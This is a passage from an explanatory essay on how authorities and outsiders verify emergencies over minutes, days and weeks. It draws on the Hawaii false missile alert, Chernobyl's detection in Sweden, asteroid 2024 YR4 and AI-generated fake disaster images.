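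At 8.05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a night-shift supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced missile drill by telephoning the day shift. MPR News (2018) reported that the drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". One officer believed the message and at 8.07 sent a statewide alert that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII".

After Hawaii's false missile alert, officials took about three minutes to check the threat. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's timeline shows that by 8.10 the head of the state's military forces had confirmed with US Pacific Command that nobody had launched a missile. But the first official denial on social media came 13 minutes after the alert, and the correction through the alert system came after 38, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. A real missile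 from North Korea would have landed well before that correction. Overloaded mobile networks kept officials from reaching one another, and calls from the public swamped the agency's phone lines, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

#### How signed alerts work

American emergency alerts pass through a gateway called IPAWS, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* describes it as a link between the authorities that issue alerts and the networks that deliver them. A local official decides an alert is needed, writes it in a standard format and gets any required approval. Software signs the message and sends it to the gateway, which passes it on to phone companies and broadcasters.

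A broadcaster's receiver checks the signature through a chain of certificates, much as a C2PA checker does. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires receivers to reject messages in this format if the signature is invalid, according to TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Updates Expiring IPAWS Certification*. Receivers should therefore reject a forged alert sent by a stranger.

The Hawaii alert came from an authorised officer using the agency's own equipment, so it would have passed a signature check. The message was authentic, but the officer had misinterpreted the telephone call that prompted it.

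A second officer might have caught the mistake, but the agency didn't require one to confirm a missile alert. It has since introduced a two-person rule and a quick way to retract an alert, ABC7 reported. Two officers who hear the same misleading call could make the same mistake, so the second should confirm the threat with the military directly. That would add a little time, but much less than it takes to correct a false alert.

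Signature checks can also block genuine warnings. In a bulletin reproduced in SBE Chapter 36's *EAS Digital Certification Update Required* (2024), FEMA warned that receivers without a new certificate would stop authenticating emergency alerts after 28 April. A station that missed the update might reject a real tsunami warning unless it also arrived by another route. That mistake could lead to deaths, whereas wrongly rejecting a UAP video's signature would only cause some delay.

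Signatures also don't protect people who see a warning outside the official system. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (September 2026) described a wave of fake severe-weather warnings, each aimed at a single state. A public list of current official alerts would help here, as the list of released files did with the giant UFO.

In the first minutes, an authority can usually confirm who detected the threat and whether they meant to report it, but little else. It should tell people what to do, name the source of the warning and say when the next message will come. It should also have a correction written in advance. Releasing video at this stage would do little good, because people would lose time watching it and could not tell whether it was real.

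### Days: Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public. Two days later, workers arriving at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off radiation detectors.

Staff at Forsmark also found radioactivity on cars, on the ground and in puddles, although no instrument showed a fault at the plant (Snihs 1986, *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*). They responded as if the plant were leaking. About an hour after the alarm, managers sent roughly 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.

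Reports of raised radiation elsewhere in Sweden, and in Finland and Norway, soon suggested that the source was abroad. Geologists in Uppsala took a spectrometer onto their roof and found that the extra radiation was not natural, according to SGU, Sweden's geological survey. They told the national radiation institute that afternoon. Swedish experts then used 72 hours of wind data to trace the radioactivity back towards the Soviet Union, according to RFE/RL.

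| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 1.23 a.m. | The reactor explodes |
| 27 April, 2 p.m. | Evacuation of the nearby town of Pripyat begins |
| 28 April, 9 a.m. | Alarm at Forsmark, by the clock time in WISE International |
| 28 April, about noon | Reports reach Sweden's radiation institute |
| 28 April, 9 p.m. | Moscow television announces an accident |

Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. Their four-sentence announcement then admitted that a reactor was damaged but gave no date, casualty figure or radiation level. It came almost 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the Forsmark alarm.

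The fallout that reached Sweden showed that a reactor had leaked somewhere upwind, which made further denial very hard. It could not show why the reactor had exploded or how many people were hurt. It also arrived too late to help the people of Pripyat, who needed a warning from their own government.

Sweden handled the uncertainty better. Forsmark returned to normal operations that evening, once the evidence pointed to a source outside the plant. While their estimate of the total dose was still very tentative, the authorities then took measurements across the country and temporarily restricted grazing to keep radioactivity out of milk, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Within days, an authority can publish its measurements, say which explanations it has ruled out, and take precautions it can later lift.

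### Weeks: asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and three computing centres soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when the chance of impact exceeds 1 per cent and the object is larger than about 10 metres. 2024 YR4 was probably 40 to 90 metres across.

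| Date | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3% at the three centres |
| 20 February | Below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The probability rose and then collapsed because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and Earth covers 12,700 kilometres of it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

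IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the probability of impact, the possible date, the regions at risk, the likely damage and when new observations would be possible. It also said that the probability could climb to tens of per cent but would more likely fall below the threshold. Readers who knew this had less reason to see the later rise as a sign that a cover-up was failing.

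#### Checking by outsiders

Anyone could recompute the orbit, because the observations were in a free public database. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) counts 504 observations from 63 stations. The network kept some overlap between observatories so that no result depended on one telescope. The three centres used separate methods but largely the same observations, so their agreement guarded against faulty calculations more than against faulty data.

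By spring 2025 astronomers had ruled out a collision between asteroid 2024 YR4 and Earth in 2032, but the asteroid still had a roughly 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it again in February 2026. They calculated that it would miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, and ruled out any collision with Earth for the next century.

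Deen and Lam (2026), two researchers outside the official centres, reached a similar answer in *2024 YR4*. They identified faint possible traces of the asteroid in images from 2016 and calculated a miss distance of 22,001 kilometres. Some of the images weren't public, so they had to ask the survey team for access.

### Fake disaster images in real emergencies

After earthquakes devastated parts of Venezuela in June 2026, AI-generated scenes of collapsing buildings and invented victims circulated online (Navarro Sorolla, 2026, *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*). One image showed a partly collapsed hotel, but the hotel's representatives said the building was undamaged (Sanchez Bustamante, 2026, *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial*).

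False evacuation alerts, which nobody has said were made with AI, did more obvious harm. They sent thousands of people running, according to Vega Lavado's *Venezuela* (2026), and the government told citizens to rely only on official channels. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reported in *Diosdado Cabello desmiente 'fake' de supuesta alerta de tsunami en Venezuela* (2026) that Diosdado Cabello denied there was any tsunami alert. Nine months earlier, Venezuela's communications minister had called genuine footage of the boat strike AI-generated, which gave listeners a reason to doubt official denials. Cabello could have pointed them to tide gauges and tsunami centres outside Venezuela's control.

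A British case shows how a precaution can cause disruption. After a small earthquake in December 2025, a suspected AI-generated picture appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. According to Misbar (2025), Network Rail learned of it at 12.30 a.m. and stopped trains at once. 1News (2025) reported that inspections took about an hour and a half and delayed 32 services.

Stopping the trains was reasonable. Detection software does badly on crisis footage, and even proof that the picture was fake would not have shown that the bridge was safe after an earthquake. Inspecting the bridge established whether it was safe. Repeated hoaxes would make stopping trains and inspecting bridges expensive, so cameras or sensors on important bridges could be worth the money.

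Chinese police have punished people for posting false disaster reports. 千龙网's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026) describes penalties for a man who used AI to show a shop wrecked by a typhoon and for a user who wrote that a tornado had killed eight people, a claim it calls baseless and officially unverified. Punishing deliberate fabrication may deter hoaxes. But if lack of official confirmation were enough for a penalty, a Pripyat resident who reported the Chernobyl explosion before officials confirmed it could have been punished too.

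### Speaking early or waiting

Emergency managers have good reason to speak early, because rumours spread when officials say nothing. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours slow disaster relief and spread faster than managers can answer them. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, some posts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which gave anyone who believed them a reason not to apply.

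Scientists who prefer to wait worry about publishing something they will have to withdraw. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that NASA made few early statements about the asteroid because the risk would probably disappear. One NASA official thought it was too early to publish maps of where it might hit. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to cover countries that weren't on the original. Yet Borzych warns that releasing too little information can cause mistrust.

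The two groups disagree partly because they face different deadlines. Waiting three weeks did little harm when the possible asteroid impact was almost eight years away, but it would be indefensible for a tsunami. Officials can publish measurements early and hold back their interpretation until they have checked it. NASA's asteroid centre similarly suggested having a page of basic facts approved in advance for release.

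Better instruments can shorten the wait. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have removed 2024 YR4 from the risk list early on.

### What outsiders can measure

| Event | Evidence available to outsiders | Typical delay | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or underground nuclear test | Ground waves | Minutes | Casualties, or proof that a blast was nuclear |
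| Tsunami | Sea level at gauges and buoys | Minutes to hours | Local damage |
| Reactor accident | Radioactive particles downwind | Hours to days | Cause, and doses near the plant |
| Asteroid | Positions in the sky | Hours to weeks | Exact size and composition |
| Large wildfire | Satellite images of heat and smoke | Hours | How it started |
| Early outbreak | Infected travellers | Weeks | Number of cases at the source |
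| Cyberattack | Services that stop working | Minutes, if there is an outage | Who did it and how |

Most evidence of an early outbreak is in local hospitals, where a government can withhold it, whereas the nuclear test monitoring network can detect explosions from abroad. Outsiders may have to estimate an outbreak's size from the few infected people who travel. In January 2020, when China had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus in Wuhan, researchers at Imperial College London used three cases found abroad to estimate the true number. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. Over a ten-day period, each infected person therefore had roughly a 1 in 575 chance of flying abroad, so three cases overseas implied about 1,700 infections. The estimate was very uncertain because it relied on so few cases, but it showed that the official count was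 probably far too low.

A cyberattack can be even harder to verify. Outsiders may see that a bank or power company has stopped working, but a faulty update can cause the same outage. The evidence that distinguishes an attack from a fault is mostly in the victim's computer records, which the victim can withhold and an intruder can alter. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government that blames a foreign state within hours should therefore say how confident it is, and give outside investigators copies of the malware and the records as soon as it can.
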